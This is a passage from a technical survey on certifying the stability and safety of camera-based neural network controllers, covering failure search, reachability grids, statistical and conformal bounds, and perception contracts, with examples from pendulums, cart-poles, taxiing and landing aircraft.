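The last part of the method is a bisection on r. If the search finds a failing start in the ball of radius 1 but none in the ball of radius 0.5, the method next tries 0.75 and keeps halving the gap. After ten halvings, the gap is about a thousandth of its original width. The largest passing ball is certainly smaller than the upper end, where the search found a start that fails the test, but it may also be smaller than the lower end, because the search could have missed a failing start there.

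### From a pendulum to a thousand states

Havens and colleagues first tested the search on the pendulum of Yin and colleagues, whose small network receives the angle and speed directly. Yin and colleagues had used matrix inequalities to certify an ellipse of starting states. The search produced a disc and an ellipse that both contained the certified one. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, Havens and colleagues could also plot the true region, and the regions from the search were much closer to it in size than the certified ellipse was. However, the user has to choose the shape of the ellipse in advance. Trying random shapes gave larger regions than the disc, and diamonds gave even larger ones.

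They then trained a much larger network to balance the same pendulum from its last two images. The true region and the estimates of it were similar to those for the state-based controller.

A pole on a cart has four states: the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. With T = 200 and δ = 0.1, the search gave a radius of 0.181 for a controller that receives the state and 0.283 for one that receives images. If only the pole's angle is off, these radii correspond to leans of about 10 and 16 degrees. Adding a second link on top of the pole gives the system six states and makes it much harder to balance. The radii fell to 0.034 and 0.077, or about 2 and 4 degrees.

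The two controllers are separately trained networks of different designs, and their true regions on the single pole also had different shapes. The larger radii for images therefore don't mean that a camera makes balancing easier.

More importantly, the estimated regions for the single pole contained starts that fail. Havens and colleagues found these by plotting the slice of the true region where the cart starts at rest in the centre. They suggest that the search may have stopped at a local maximum, or that the test after 200 steps may have accepted starts that don't converge. The second explanation is plausible because, with δ = 0.1, a run passes if it ends within 0.316 of the target, and that distance is larger than either radius. A cart that started near the centre and was slowly rolling away could therefore pass. The true region for the double pole has six dimensions and couldn't be drawn,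 so we don't know whether those estimates have the same problem.

To test how the method scales, they used the system from the sum-of-squares example, ẋ = −(1 − xᵀMx)·x, with its known region xᵀMx < 1. The largest ball inside this region has radius 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. They tried ten random matrices M for each of several sizes from 2 to 500 states, and one with 1,000 states, which took less than four hours on a laptop. The estimated radii were all close to the true ones, but slightly too large on average.

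Havens and colleagues attribute the excess to their choice of δ, but more likely the search stopped before it had found the narrowest axis of the ellipsoid, where a growing ball first meets failing states. They ran T = 100 steps of 0.1, or 10 units of time. Solving the equation for V = xᵀMx shows that any start with V more than about two billionths above 1 diverges to infinity within that time, so practically every failing start fails the test, whatever δ is. Each update turns ξ towards the narrowest axis, but only slowly if other axes are almost as narrow, as often happens with hundreds of them.

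### Choosing T and δ, and what an empty search means

If T is too short, the test accepts starts that fail later. If T is very long, every run from inside the region ends very close to the target, so L is almost flat there and its gradient does little to guide the search. Havens and colleagues measured this second effect on the state-based pendulum, using an ellipse that only just reached the failing states. As T grew, the standard update needed many more iterations. The version that jumps to the surface took about the same number for every T, presumably because it uses the gradient's direction but not its length.

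The lower limit on δ in a camera loop is the size of the set in which the machine settles. The cart-pole example suggests an upper limit too, because a δ that accepts final states outside the starting ball will count slow failures as successes. One check that takes little computation is to simulate again from the worst starts the search found, for several times as long. This also separates starts that really fail from those that were only slow to settle.

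A failing start that survives this check disproves the stability claim for the simulated loop, so some formal verifiers look for one before attempting a proof. Failing starts may still exist when the search finds none, because L may have many local maxima and a small pocket of them may lie in a flat area where no gradient leads towards it. Havens and colleagues recommend restarting from several random points and taking the worst result, but they say this does not guarantee finding the global maximum.

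Samples can prove that a system is stable if they are dense enough and the system's outputs can change only at a limited rate. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) presents such a method, which needs no formula for the system and uses no statistics. However, digital images violate its limit on the rate of change.

### Computing all the failing starts backwards on a grid

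The gradient search returns one failing start at a time. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) estimate the whole set of failing starts with the grid method of the previous section. They render one image at each grid point and record the policy's action there. They then work backwards from the states that the machine must avoid, so the result concerns safety and not convergence.

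In one of their examples, an airplane taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. A network estimates the distance and heading from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The airplane fails if it gets 10 metres away from the centreline.

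The grid had 101 points in each dimension, or about a million points. Rendering the images and computing the result took around 6.5 hours. Simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, at six seconds per run. The grid method is faster because it renders each state once, while separate runs render similar states repeatedly. The second example, a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera, has five state variables, which required 24 million grid points. The computation took 6.5 days, including six days for rendering and running the network. Full runs would have taken about 11,000 days.

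The maps showed failures that nobody had been looking for. From some starting positions in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the airplane off the edge. The airplane stayed on course when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. In the office, the robot drove into a glass door and into one wall. When they gave that wall the colour of a different one, the network produced a sensible path.

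Including the weather and the time of day adds dimensions to the grid. In a follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal trained a neural network to approximate the result of the backward computation for three times of day and two kinds of sky. This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid, and they expect the gap to widen with more dimensions. They trained a separate network for each of five runways because training a single one for all of them was unstable.

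Neither version proves that the remaining starts are safe, because nobody has bounded the error between the grid points or the error of the learned network. But both are much better than random runs at finding rare failures. When Chakraborty and Bansal tried random starts, they needed 145 runs on average to find the runway-marking failure once.

### What a batch of clean runs proves

Random runs have an advantage that neither of the searches has: we can calculate what it means when none of them fails. Suppose that we draw starting states at random and that each run fails with an unknown probability p. Then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were greater than 1 − β^(1/N), this would happen with a probability below β. So after N clean runs we can state with confidence 1 − β that

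p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

For N = 299 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.997 per cent, so a batch of 299 runs without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 per cent. With 298 runs, the bound would be just above 1 per cent. The 95 per cent refers to the procedure. If the loop fails more than 1 per cent of the time, fewer than one batch in twenty will have no failures.

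| Clean runs | Bound on failure probability, 95% confidence | Same, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

Raising the confidence is cheap, while lowering the bound is expensive. Each additional factor of ten in reliability takes ten times as many runs.

*Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and its extension to batches with some failures. If v of the N runs fail, the bound is the largest failure probability p for which the probability of v or fewer failures is at least β. With one failure, we need 473 runs instead of 299 to claim a bound of 1 per cent.

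This calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the number of states, so it is useful for policies that no formal tool can handle. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robot arms that learned from human demonstrations to act on camera images. Researchers commonly evaluate such robots with fewer than 50 runs, so even if every run succeeds, the true failure rate could still be several per cent. The paper also tightens the standard bound slightly. That bound is usually more cautious than its stated confidence requires, because the number of successes is a whole number. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count removes this excess caution.

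The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starts before the first run. Testing until the results look good breaks this assumption, and so does testing through sunset, because the light changes. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so they can't be counted as separate runs.

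The runs of a gradient search don't count towards the 299, because each start depends on earlier ones. But we can combine the two methods by using the search to choose a ball, fixing that ball, and then drawing 299 fresh starts uniformly from it. Dietrich and colleagues insist on this order because a set fitted to a batch of samples will look better on those samples than it is. If a fresh run fails and we want to try a smaller ball, we have to divide β among the attempts. To allow for up to five attempts, we use β = 0.01 for each, which requires 459 successful runs per attempt.

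### The starts behind the percentage

A failure probability of 1 per cent applies only to the distribution from which we drew the starting states. If the real machine starts more often in states where the loop fails, its failure probability can be much higher. But if no starting state is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, the failure probability in operation is at most c times the bound from the test. With c = 20, a bound of 1 per cent becomes 20 per cent.

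The failing starts may also be concentrated in one region, which can span much of each variable's range when the machine has many state variables. Suppose we draw starts uniformly from a box and all the failing ones lie in a smaller box with 1 per cent of the volume. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, the smaller box covers a tenth of each variable's range. For the double pole on a cart, which has six, it covers 46 per cent of each range, because 0.46⁶ is about 0.01.

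If one random run in 145 hits the runway marking failure, a hundred random runs will miss it about half the time, and 299 will miss it 13 per cent of the time. So 299 successful runs in a row don't rule out this failure, which affects 0.7 per cent of starts and occurs every time a run begins from one of them.

This also limits what sampling can do for invariant sets. Dietrich and colleagues studied a simple model of a two-legged walker going down a slope, and looked for a set of states that a walker starting inside would still be in one footstep later. By fitting ellipsoids to samples, they found a set ten times as large as one that a formal method had certified. In a test with 13,000 samples, the walker left the larger set after one step from 1.58 per cent of the starts in it, compared with none for the certified set.

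Even a few such exceptions break a Lyapunov argument, because a trajectory may start at a good state and reach a bad one. This did not seem to happen much for the walker. The share of walkers outside the set fell as the number of footsteps grew to 20, although this check covered only where each walker ended up, not the steps in between. In another example, a pair of circular regions approximated with a single ellipse, the one-step result became noticeably less accurate after two steps.

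### Conformal bounds on the perception error and on the whole trajectory

Counting passes and failures makes no use of what we know about how the machine moves. Several recent methods use sampling only for the camera and the network, and analyze the rest with a formal reachability tool. Most of them rely on conformal prediction, which turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next error.

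Nineteen independent runs are enough to give a 95 per cent bound on the largest perception error in the next run. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. The bound is therefore the largest error seen in the 19 runs. In general, with N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest of the runs' largest errors, where k is (N + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

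This guarantee differs slightly from the one for clean runs because its 95 per cent is an average over both the N measured runs and the new one. With an unlucky set of measured runs, the bound may cover somewhat less than 95 per cent of future runs.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, apply the idea to end-to-end policies for a pendulum, a car in a valley and a pole on a cart. They train a small network to imitate the image policy using the state, and compute its reachable sets with a standard tool. The tool doesn't have to handle a camera because the network takes no images as input. They then run both controllers from the same random starts and measure how far apart the two trajectories get. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a bound, and enlarging the reachable sets by this bound gives sets that contain the image-based trajectory with the chosen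 probability. A second version compares the two controllers' actions instead. As before, the probability is over the chosen distribution of starts, here uniform.

If the policy has a separate perception network, we can bound that network's error directly. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for the car in the valley, which is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to gain momentum first. One network estimates the car's position from a blurred 400 by 600 pixel greyscale picture, and a small second network chooses the thrust.

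The estimate is much worse in some places than in others, so a single bound for all positions would be too loose. The method therefore divides the road into regions and computes a separate bound for each, using the largest error of each run within that region. The failure probabilities of these bounds must add up to no more than 5 per cent, so with seven regions and equal shares, each bound may fail with a probability of about 0.7 per cent. The reachability tool then uses the largest error that the bound allows in whichever region the car may be.

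They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds, and 2,000 for testing. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method whose error bounds vary with time instead of position. The width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all 90 steps, and the coverage is the share of test runs in which the error stayed within its bounds.

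| Error bounds | Total width | Verification time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position, 3 regions | 6.072 | 100 hours | 95.3% |
| By position, 5 regions | 5.141 | 131 hours | 94.7% |
| By position, 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time (best result) | 5.508 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the width by about a fifth but took more than five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow both cases separately, and this happens more often with more regions. The coverage figures slightly below 95 per cent don't contradict the theory, since deviations of this size are normal with 1,500 runs for the bounds and 2,000 for the test.

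The resulting claim is stronger than a pass rate in one respect, because it includes where the car will be at each step. But it covers only 90 steps and applies only to runs with the same controller, blur and distribution of starts as the sample. A different controller would take the car to different places and might expose it to different errors.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal trained a classifier to recognise images that precede a failure on the runway, and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it catches a failing image with at least a chosen probability. When the classifier raises an alarm, a backup controller takes over. They labelled the training images with their learned approximation of the failing set, so the guarantee covers only agreement with these labels, and a failing start that the approximation missed counts as safe.

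### Random starts, but every condition

Lighting and weather are harder to sample fairly than starting states, because we rarely know how often each condition will occur. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample the starting states, then try to prove that each sampled start is safe under all conditions.

The proof requires a formula for the camera. A network trained for this purpose generates an image from a state and ten further numbers, which stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light or the texture of the road. Starting from a single sampled state, a verifier computes all the states that the vehicle could reach in K steps while the ten numbers vary freely within their range. The start counts as verified if all of these states lie inside the lane. This is much easier than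 verifying a whole box of starting states, since the set begins as a single point and grows only because the conditions vary.

If the verifier succeeds for a fraction v of N independent starts, then with confidence 1 − δ′ a new start is safe with a probability of at least

v − √( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) )

Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000. At 95 per cent confidence, the square root comes to 3.0 percentage points, so they could claim at most 97 per cent even if every start passed. In that case, the formula for clean runs would give 99.85 per cent. The simpler formula loses little precision when many starts fail, but it does not distinguish a very good controller from an almost perfect one.

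The researchers also trained controllers to do well on this measure, with extra practice on starts that were hard to verify. They tested the controllers on a simulated taxiing airplane, a simulated lane-following car, and a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In all three settings, the guaranteed probability of staying in the lane was higher than with three existing methods of training safe controllers, while ordinary driving performance remained about the same.

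The images in these tests were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers compared with 42,336 for the pendulum. The guarantee also assumes that for every real picture, in every state and condition, some setting of the ten numbers generates a picture within a fixed distance ε of it. If the generator cannot produce pictures of some condition, sampling more starts will not test that condition. Ma and colleagues argue that enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator make the assumption reasonable. For the model car, they adapted the generator from the driving simulator using 400 hand-labelled photographs.

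## Measuring how wrong the perception network can be

When a loop has a separate perception network, we can treat the camera and the network as one sensor with an error, and analyse the loop without a formula for the camera. If we can bound the error, the rest of the analysis needs no images. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit.

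Let h(x, ξ) be the image in state x under conditions ξ, p the network, and Cx the quantity it estimates. The error is

e(x, ξ) = p(h(x, ξ)) − Cx

A perception error bound is a number γ such that |e(x, ξ)| ≤ γ for every state and condition in a stated set. The set matters as much as the number because the error can be much larger outside it. For example, an estimate of the pendulum's angle might be within half a degree for small leans in even light, but wrong by 40 degrees when a shadow falls on the wall behind the rod.

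A network verifier can't prove such a bound by itself. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that the bound compares the estimate with the true state, which is not an input to the network. We therefore need images labelled with the true state, and some argument that extends the result to images nobody has taken.

### Dense samples and a limit on the slope

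Dean and colleagues extend the result with a smoothness assumption. They consider fixed conditions, and suppose that the error changes at a rate of at most S as the state moves away from a sampled state x_d, up to a distance r:

|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S·|x − x_d|

It follows that |e(x)| ≤ |e(x_d)| + S·|x − x_d|, so each labelled image bounds the error at every state in a ball around x_d.

The number of images needed depends on the number of state variables. Suppose the error has Lipschitz constant 2, meaning it changes by at most twice the largest change in any state variable. Suppose also that each variable ranges from −1 to 1 and that we take an image at every point of a grid with spacing 0.01. Every state is within 0.005 of a grid point in each variable, so the error at any state is at most the largest measured error plus 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. The grid has 201 points per variable, so two variables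 need about 40,000 images and six need about 6.6 × 10^13. At a thousand images per second, the two-variable grid takes 40 seconds and the six-variable grid about 2,100 years. Widening the spacing to 0.1 reduces the six-variable grid to 86 million images, but increases the amount added to the largest measured error from 0.01 to 0.1.

The images only need to cover variables that change the picture, so 201 are enough for the pendulum. Speeds can be left out unless they blur the picture. But a free-flying camera has three coordinates of position and three of orientation, and every condition we want to cover, such as brightness, adds another dimension.

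The user also has to find S. Dean and colleagues take a second set of images around each sample and compute the largest slope Ŝ among them. If every state in the ball is within ε of one of these images, then

S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + ε/τ) + L·ε/τ

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error, and τ is a distance such that the steepest slope occurs at least that far from the sample. The samples can't supply L. Since S is never larger than L, someone who knows L could also use it directly, but the formula makes a crude value of L useful. With L = 50, Ŝ = 1.8 and ε/τ = 0.01, it gives a slope limit of 2.3 instead of 50.

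No finite L exists for a digital camera, because the picture changes in jumps. If these jumps change the estimate only slightly, we can add the size of the largest change to the bound. Large changes in the estimate are more dangerous. For example, the network that misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline could be right at one position and wrong by metres at the next.

One way to look for such jumps is to repeatedly halve the grid spacing and recompute the largest slope between neighbouring samples. The slope levels off if the error is smooth, but roughly doubles with each halving if there is a jump. This test can't detect a region of bad estimates that lies entirely between grid points, although new images at random positions may fall inside it.

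### Keeping the machine near its samples

A bound of this kind holds only near the sampled states, and the machine stays near them only if the estimates are good. The main theorem of Dean and colleagues resolves this circularity for machines with linear dynamics. Let R be the largest error at the samples, and d the furthest the machine would get from them with perfect estimates. Let G be the gain of the closed loop from errors to movement, so that errors of size E push the machine off course by at most G·E. If D is the machine's largest distance from the samples, then

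D ≤ d + G·E

E ≤ R + S·D

When S·G is below 1, combining the two gives

E ≤ (R + S·d) / (1 − S·G)

D ≤ (d + G·R) / (1 − S·G)

The theorem also requires the bound on D to be at most r, so that the machine never leaves the region where the slope limit applies. The argument isn't circular because an error affects only later states, so we can apply the two inequalities one step at a time. (The paper prints d in place of S·d in the bound on E, which makes the bound too small when S exceeds 1.)

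With R = 0.02, S = 0.2, d = 0.05 and G = 2, the error stays below 0.05 and the machine stays within 0.15 of its samples. With G = 5, S·G equals 1 and the theorem gives no bound. A designer can then choose a controller that reacts less to its measurements, but it will follow its path less closely. Dean and colleagues put the condition into the optimization that computes the controller, so it finds the best compromise. They also show that the condition can't be relaxed in general. For some systems, they construct an error with slope S that makes the loop unstable as soon as G reaches 1/S.

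The experiments used 64 by 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle and 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The circle and the vehicle each moved like a point mass in the plane and had to follow a repeating path. The dashboard experiments used two kinds of perception, a small convolutional network that needed about 30,000 training images and a program that matched visual features against a database of around 200 images with known positions.

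The measured errors grew with distance from the nearest training point, as the theorem assumes. In 200 runs for each setting, the robust controllers stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, designed without the condition, drove the system away from the data until perception failed. Feature matching can fail abruptly, which would break the smoothness assumption, but the robust controllers seem to have avoided the places where this happens. The slopes in these experiments came from sampled images, so the error bounds are estimates, although the theorem is proven.

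### Estimating the largest error from held-out images

If nobody can justify a slope limit, we can still get statistical information about the error from images held out from training. We can use extreme-value theory to estimate the largest possible error from the largest errors in separate batches. For example, we might divide 50,000 images into 50 batches of 1,000, record the largest error in each batch, and fit a distribution that such maxima usually follow. If the fitted distribution ends at a finite value, that value is the estimate.

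The estimate can miss any cause of error that is absent from the sample. If glare ruins one image in 100,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50,000 images contains it, and the fit will then look good despite the omission. We can sometimes detect an unreliable fit because its end point moves when we change the batch size or add more images. Dean and colleagues warn that the bootstrap, which resamples the same data to judge the uncertainty of an estimate, is generally unreliable for a maximum.

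*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) gives a more limited error bound, which holds with high probability and only in a "trusted domain" near the data. The planner then looks for paths along which the machine can rely on this bound.

Conformal prediction doesn't require a fitted distribution, but the probability it gives applies to one image and can be misread as a guarantee for a whole run. Suppose the error stays below γ in 95 per cent of images. If larger errors occurred independently, about 99 per cent of 90-image runs would contain at least one, and a proof that treats γ as a certain limit would not cover those runs. In a real loop the errors are related, since one bad image can lead the machine to a place where the next is also bad.

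The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. Geng and colleagues explain that this makes the bounds very loose in long runs. For a 5 per cent failure probability over 90 steps, each step is allowed only 0.056 per cent, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Using the largest error of each run, as in the earlier calculation, requires only 19 runs.

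A bound that varies with the state avoids applying the worst error everywhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), the first version of Geng and colleagues' method, gave every region the same confidence level. The later version also chooses how to divide the permitted failure probability among the regions. *VISION-SLS* (2026) uses a state-dependent error bound to design the controller itself.

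### Proving that a keypoint detector tolerates a changed picture

For a picture whose true state is known, network verifiers can help answer the narrower question of how far the estimate moves when something other than the state changes the picture. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, answer this for a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked airplane. Another program uses those keypoints to calculate the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

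For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, which gives every pixel a score, and places the keypoint at the pixel with the highest score. Starting from an original photograph and up to four altered copies, the method considers all weighted averages of these pictures. It works in two stages:

1. A bound-propagation tool computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from these averages.
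2. A mixed-integer solver searches the set for heatmaps whose highest scores put the keypoints outside the permitted error. If none exist, the network is certified for all the averaged pictures.

The permitted error applies to all the keypoints jointly, which helps when their errors offset each other. For example, suppose two keypoints on a line have errors a and b, and the task requires |a + b| ≤ 2. Errors of 5 and −4 are then acceptable. A method that checks each keypoint separately has to impose something like |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1, so it rejects these errors. The earlier *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) used separate checks.

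Luo and Liu pasted objects such as people and vehicles into 200 photographs. At the full tolerance, the airplane's orientation may be off by 10 degrees about each axis and its position by 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. The table compares the share of pictures each method certified with the share that passed a test on 100 random averages.

| Added objects | Tolerance | Passed the test | Joint method | Separate checks |
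|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, beside the airplane | Full | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 1, beside the airplane | One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1, beside the airplane | One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
| 4, overlapping it | Full | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| 4, overlapping it | One tenth | 67.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

These percentages leave out photographs on which the network already exceeded the tolerance before any change. At one tenth of the full tolerance, the network was accurate enough to begin with on only 97 of the 200 photographs, so the 10.3 per cent is 10 of those 97. Much of the gap between testing and certification comes from the first stage, whose set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is wrong.

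Average times per photograph ranged from 9 to 37 seconds with objects beside the airplane and from 24 to 253 seconds with overlapping ones. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 by 64 pixel colour images, which makes it much larger than the controllers that matrix inequalities can handle. However, some of the certified changes are small. The brightness tests covered shifts of at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the contrast tests covered changes of at most 1 per cent.

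A more basic limitation is that averaging pictures doesn't reproduce the effect of moving the camera. The average of a rod leaning left and a rod leaning right is a picture of two faint rods, while a real rod moving between those positions would pass through upright. So the proof covers changes in appearance around one photograph, but not the states between photographs. Luo and Liu also use a linear approximation to convert the tolerance on the airplane's pose into one on the keypoints, so their proof is exact for the keypoints but not for the pose.

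### Starting from the error that the controller can tolerate

A correct error bound may still be too loose to prove anything about the control loop. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues therefore first calculate which estimates would keep the machine safe, then measure how often the network's estimates are among them.

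In one example, Hsieh and colleagues consider a car that stays in its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel images. The software uses the markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. They divide the possible states into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear function that predicts the average estimate from the true values, which captures any systematic error. They then analyse the controller's code to find the largest set of estimates around this average that keeps the car safe.

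This gives a simple replacement for the camera and network, M, which assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible estimates. The loop with M in it is safe by construction. Hsieh and colleagues then used sampling to check whether the real estimates lie in M(x). In parts of the state space they found, with a probability of at least 0.9, that over 90 per cent of the estimates did. But the agreement could be poor in very safe states, such as when a car is in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. This makes sense if the safety condition requires that the car never move further from the centre, because a car exactly at the centre then has no room for steering error.

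In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues call a description of the tolerable errors a perception contract, and learn it from a finite set of images. Their contracts ensure that an invariant set remains invariant. As Mitra and colleagues note, M(x) can differ in size and shape from state to state, so a contract can be much less restrictive than a single number γ. A contract can't serve directly as an alarm during operation, because finding M(x) requires the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps each estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability.

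### Lyapunov perception contracts

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend contracts from safety to convergence. An operating design domain is the range of conditions, such as lighting and weather, in which a machine is supposed to work. Let o(x, ξ) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x under conditions ξ, and let the machine move according to ẋ = f(x, o(x, ξ)). The user supplies a function V and a small target set X*, such that V is at most c inside X* and larger than c outside. M is a Lyapunov perception contract for a set of conditions Ξ if it satisfies two requirements:

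1. Conformance: o(x, ξ) is in M(x) for every state x and every ξ in Ξ.
2. Correctness: ∇V(x)·f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every x and every estimate y in M(x), where W is zero in X* and positive elsewhere.

The first requirement ensures that the actual estimate is always one of the y's covered by the second requirement. V therefore falls whenever the machine is outside X*, and the machine converges to X*.

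To construct a contract, the method represents M(x) as a ball and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random states and conditions, and record the network's estimate for each.
2. Use regression to fit the centre of the ball as a function of x.
3. Fit the radius so that a chosen share of the estimates, say 91 per cent, lies inside the ball.
4. Divide the states into small cells and compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each, allowing every estimate in the ball. If this bound is negative everywhere outside X*, stop.
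5. Otherwise, remove some of the conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, always keeping a nominal condition such as clear daylight, and repeat.

For V, Li and colleagues suggest starting with a Lyapunov function for the same controller with perfect measurements. The procedure eventually succeeds under their assumptions, including that the loop is stable in the nominal condition.

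They applied it to a simulated airplane that lands by camera. The airplane starts 2,300 metres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and follows a 3-degree slope at 10 metres per second. A network finds keypoints on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the airplane's position. Other sensors supply its orientation. With the position error x_e as a vector and φ_e, θ_e and ψ_e for the errors in roll, pitch and yaw, the Lyapunov function is

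V = ½·|x_e|² + 5·(1 − cos φ_e) + 5·(1 − cos θ_e) + 5·(1 − cos ψ_e)

The target set is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error within 3.6 metres.

V shows why the target can't be a single point. Suppose the airplane is on the right path with the right orientation, but a distance s behind schedule. If the estimate of s is off by w, the controller changes the speed in proportion to s + w, and V changes at a rate of −k·s·(s + w), where k is the controller's gain. V rises if the network underestimates s by more than s itself. At the edge of the target set, where s is 3.6 metres, any underestimate must therefore be smaller than 3.6 metres, which is 0.16 per cent of the distance to the runway at the start of the approach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can be too large for the condition to hold everywhere, so they check it only in a region of interest.

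The proof also guarantees only slow convergence. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target set. The approach takes 230 seconds, so the guaranteed fall over a whole landing is 0.23. An airplane with a position error of 4 metres and no error in orientation has V = 8, and at the guaranteed rate it would need 25 minutes to reach the target set. The airplane may converge much faster in practice, but the certificate alone doesn't prove that it will be on course before it lands.

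In images from the Gazebo simulator, the brightness of the ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. In Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, the brightness ranged from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. For both sets of images, the method found contracts and the subsets of conditions in which the stability check succeeds. These subsets have irregular shapes because one condition can compensate for another.

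*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the landing system, explains some of these shapes. It used the Gazebo images and the same ranges of light, but required the airplane to stay inside a narrowing corridor and did not prove convergence. Perception was poor in many conditions with an ambient brightness below 0.6, but it worked at 0.4 to 0.6 when the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians and made up for the weak light. With the sun at the same angle and nearly normal ambient light, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its keypoints.

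That study also measured how well a contract fits the network. The target was for the contract to contain at least 90 per cent of estimates, with a 1 per cent margin and 99.9 per cent confidence. This requires ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples, and the study used 40,000. After 12 rounds of shrinking the conditions, the contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. Strictly, the final count needs a fresh sample, because the method fits the contract and measures the fit on the same images. With 40,000 images, reusing them probably makes little difference.

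A more serious gap is that the definition requires every estimate to be inside the contract, and only 92.4 per cent were. The proof applies to the model M, and it carries over to the real network only while the estimates stay inside M(x). In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates stayed inside, so the proof's assumption was false for around 14 estimates per landing. All 30 airplanes nevertheless stayed in the corridor, although one left the set of states the analysis had computed as reachable. By the formula for clean runs, 30 successes give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is at most 9.5 per cent.

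In the excluded conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed. The results were similar for a drone flying through gates, although its contract was much weaker and contained only 72.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. All 20 flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under the excluded ones failed. So the method was good at separating favourable conditions from unfavourable ones, even where its contracts were too inaccurate to prove anything about the real perception system.

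## Proving convergence when the perception error is bounded

Take a machine with one state variable x, a target at x = 0, and a perception network whose error we have bounded. Without control, the machine moves 10 per cent further from the target at each step. The controller pushes it back by 0.6 times the network's estimate, which is wrong by e:

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −0.6·(x(t) + e(t))

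Suppose that |e| ≤ 0.05 + 0.1·|x| as long as |x| ≤ 2. The estimate is then good to within 0.05 at the target and gets worse further away. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.6·e(t), and so

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(t)| + 0.6·(0.05 + 0.1·|x(t)|) = 0.56·|x(t)| + 0.03

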